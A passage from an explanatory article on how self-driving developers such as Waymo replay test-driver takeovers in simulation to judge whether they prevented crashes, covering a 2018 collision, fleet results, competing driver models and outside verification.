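4. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted to the simulated car.
5. They check again for contact. If there is any, they estimate how severe it would have been from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

Waymo used the software version that was in the car at the time for its published results. A newer version would have made the results look better than they should, because engineers had already used these disengagements to improve it. The old version is also the right one for judging the driver, because it is the one the driver was supervising.

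Step 4 accounts for how people react to what a car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. The vehicle behind never had to slow down, so in step 3 its recorded path may pass through the simulated car.

As an invented example, suppose a car and the vehicle following it are both travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h), 18 metres apart. The car's software would have braked at 3 metres per second squared for three seconds and then held a speed of 3 metres per second. If the follower keeps to its recorded speed, it hits the simulated car after 3.5 seconds. If a model instead makes the follower brake at 4 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap never falls below about 8 metres. The first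 replay would classify the driver's takeover as needed, and the second as unnecessary.

### The Waymo collision of October 2018

At 7:16 a.m. on 19 October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself west along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, at about 21 mph (34 km/h). It was in the second lane from the left, according to the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, which Waymo filled in. The weather was clear and the road dry. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car in the leftmost lane began to move into the Waymo car's lane to get around it.

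The test driver took manual control and started to change into the third lane, on the right. A motorcyclist travelling behind at about 28 mph (45 km/h) had just moved into that lane to overtake. The motorcycle and the right rear corner of the Waymo car collided. The motorcyclist reported injuries and went to hospital, and the car's bumper had minor damage.

Waymo's chief executive gave the company's account in *The very human challenge of safe driving*. The driver had reacted quickly to avoid an apparent collision with the merging car and had not seen the motorcyclist. The software had been tracking both vehicles and had correctly predicted what each would do. In Waymo's simulation, the software slowed the car and moved it over slightly within its lane, and there was no collision.

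If the simulation is right, this was a harmful intervention, one of the few on a public road with a published counterfactual. The result is plausible, because slowing down would have given the merging car more room, and the motorcyclist, already in the next lane, could have ridden past. But Waymo published only the conclusion, without the distances involved or its assumptions about the merging driver.

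That assumption could matter a great deal, because the merging car's recorded path reflects the emptier lane it had after the test driver swerved. In the replay, the Waymo car stays in the lane. A merging driver who noticed it might have waited, but one watching only the truck might have kept merging.

Even a correct simulation would not make the takeover unreasonable, because the driver saw a car coming across and could not have known that the software had predicted its path. The swerve is harder to defend, because the driver moved into a lane without seeing who was in it, and braking in the original lane might have dealt with the same doubt at less risk. Waymo wrote in the collision report that the driver took control "out of an abundance of caution", which fits a precautionary takeover better than the split-second reaction in the chief executive's account. Whether safety "required" this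 takeover, as the old reporting definition demanded, depends on whether one judges it by what the driver knew at the time or by what the simulation showed.

### Waymo's simulated contacts

Two years later, Schwall and colleagues applied the method to a fleet. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained drivers aboard, and 65,000 miles without a driver from January 2019 to September 2020. The cars had 20 real contacts with other road users, some as slight as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Another 27 disengagements ended in contact when replayed in simulation.

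Two of the real collisions happened after the test driver had taken over. In simulations without the takeover they were moderately worse, so Schwall and colleagues counted them by their simulated outcomes, for a total of 18 actual and 29 simulated events.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning traffic | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
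| Other | 2 | 4 |

The difference between the two columns is consistent with test drivers preventing crashes. Someone watching the road can respond to a car that turns across their path, but can do little about one that runs into them from behind. In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another car ran into the test car from behind. The simulated events were also somewhat more serious. Schwall and colleagues expected an airbag to deploy in 5 of the 29, and none of the 47 actual and simulated events was likely to cause severe injuries.

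Nearly all the events involved an error or traffic violation by another road user, so an intervention could be needed even when the automation had made no mistake. In four events, another driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing and signalling for a right turn. The test driver took over each time. In the replays, the software went ahead with the turn and the vehicles touched.

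More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since 27 did lead to contact, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements in total, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo counted every time the automated mode ended, and only a tiny fraction of these disengagements were related to safety, so the figure does not mean that 99.9 percent of the drivers' safety interventions were unnecessary. Schwall and colleagues did not publish the number of safety-related disengagements.

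The simulated collision rate depends heavily on which disengagements are counted. In an earlier example, Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, reported 69 manual disengagements in the period that Dixit and colleagues studied, leaving out those it thought safety had not required. In simulation, 13 of the 69 (19 percent) would have ended in a collision. Google classed the other 56 as safety-critical for other reasons, such as failing to yield properly to pedestrians or breaking traffic laws. A replay that checks only for collisions would treat all 56 as unnecessary.

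### What a replay has to assume

The weakest part of the method is its assumptions about how other road users would react. In one of Waymo's simulated events, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. The software braked the Waymo car to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver would not react, because the car's movement suggested a driver who was badly impaired or tired. That assumption seems sensible, but if the simulated driver had swerved out of the way at the last moment, the intervention would have been classed as unnecessary.

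For most events, Waymo used models that it had calibrated on real collisions and near-collisions. Each model produces a single response to a given situation, although real people's reaction times vary. In the invented example of the slowing car, a follower who reacts after 2.3 seconds misses the car ahead by about 70 centimetres, but one who reacts after 2.4 seconds hits it. Schwall and colleagues suggest that a future version could assign a probability to each outcome. That would at least show which verdicts would change if the driver reacted a tenth of a second sooner or later.

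Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some harmless replays might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. Waymo scored so many more takeovers as harmless that if just 1 in 1,000 of those would have ended in contact, the number of needed interventions would at least double.

The sensor data also limit the replay, because after the disengagement the sensors recorded the scene from the path the driver chose. The further the simulated car departs from that path, the less the recording matches what the software would have received. This is a reason to keep replays to a few seconds, as Waymo does. The calculation of excess looming simulates human braking for only one second, so such errors have less time to grow.

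Some researchers still let the other vehicle follow a fixed path, as in the crash-scenario simulations in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025). The paper improves on simply recording whether there was contact by grading each run by the lowest value of a measure related to time to collision. A run that stays above zero but falls to half a second or less counts as a near-crash. With grades like these, an analyst could separate an intervention that prevented a very close call from one that changed nothing.

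### Reference drivers that disagree

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares four models for judging whether a collision is preventable. It tests them on 99 severe cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways. In every case, time to collision (TTC) fell to 5 seconds or less, and the human driver avoided a crash.

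Two of the models come from the UN rules for automated lane keeping. One is a formula, which treats a collision with a slower vehicle cutting in as preventable if:

TTC > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

The 6 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 is the delay in seconds before it takes effect. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the threshold is 1.35 seconds, so a collision with a car that cuts in at a TTC of 1.5 seconds is preventable. With a delay of 0.75 seconds, which is closer to a human driver's, the threshold would be 1.75 seconds and the same collision would be unpreventable.

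The other UN model is the "competent and careful" driver described earlier, who lifts off the accelerator and then brakes hard. The remaining two models brake in anticipation of danger. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, brakes hard as soon as both the sideways and the forward distance become unsafe. The Fuzzy Safety Model, which Mattas and colleagues designed themselves, brakes gently at first and harder as the danger grows.

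The researchers also tested whether the models were too cautious by running them on 243,897 pairs of vehicles in neighbouring lanes, where neither vehicle left its lane and no reaction was necessary.

| Model | Cut-ins wrongly judged unpreventable (of 99) | Pairs in which it braked needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| UN formula | 14 | 0 |
| Competent and careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0 | 786 |
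| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

The two UN models failed because they respond only once there is an emergency. In the cases they classified as unpreventable, no human driver had braked harder than 3 metres per second squared, because the drivers had seen the other car coming and slowed down early. The anticipating models also slowed down early, but they sometimes braked for cars that did not cut in.

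All 99 cut-ins ended safely, so even a model that classified every collision as preventable would have scored 99 out of 99. Because the recordings contain no crashes, they can't be used to test whether a model overestimates drivers' ability to avoid them. Mattas and colleagues also note that in some situations a small change in the settings can reverse a model's result.

The same disagreement would carry over to a replay. If a test driver stops an automated car from moving into another lane in front of a faster vehicle, engineers who want to know whether the intervention was needed have to model how the faster vehicle's driver would have responded to the cut-in. For 99 such cases like those on the German motorways, the UN formula would give 14 collisions, and therefore 14 needed interventions, while Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would give none.

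### Checking a replay from outside

A developer that runs its own replays has the logs, the software and the models of other road users, but it also has an interest in the result. Waymo concluded from a 2018 simulation that its software would have avoided a crash that injured someone. This favorable result is not evidence of bias, and in 2020 the company published 29 simulated contacts that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. However, outsiders cannot repeat either analysis.

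Developers can answer part of this objection by testing simulations against real events. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses a closed course to check that its cars perform as its simulations assume, and it does not consider simulation alone enough to decide that a car is ready. Such tests can confirm how hard the car brakes, but they are less useful for predicting how a motorcyclist on a public road will react.

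Engineers could also start replays at moments when nobody intervened and compare the results with what happened. This would be a fair test of the simulation in ordinary driving, but the simulation may be less accurate in the situations where drivers step in.

Driverless miles are a more direct check on the replays, because no driver is there to prevent the contacts they predict. With drivers aboard, Waymo had 46 actual and simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles. At that rate, its 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about 0.5 contacts. They produced one, when another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo car. That result is compatible with the predicted rate, but with so few miles it would also be compatible if the replays had missed most of the contacts. A much larger driverless fleet, running the same software on the same roads, could test the replays properly.

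Outside review is harder. Schwall and colleagues invited other researchers to examine their events and published diagrams of the most serious ones, but no one can rerun a simulation from a diagram. California's new rules let the DMV request technical data from up to 30 seconds before a system failure, including speeds, distances and the automation's commands. An independent engineer could use these data to check the starting point of a replay and try different reaction times for the other road users. Repeating the second step would still require the company's software.

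The DMV now requires companies to report every takeover that followed a system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations". A company can no longer leave one out because the car coped in the company's own simulated replay.
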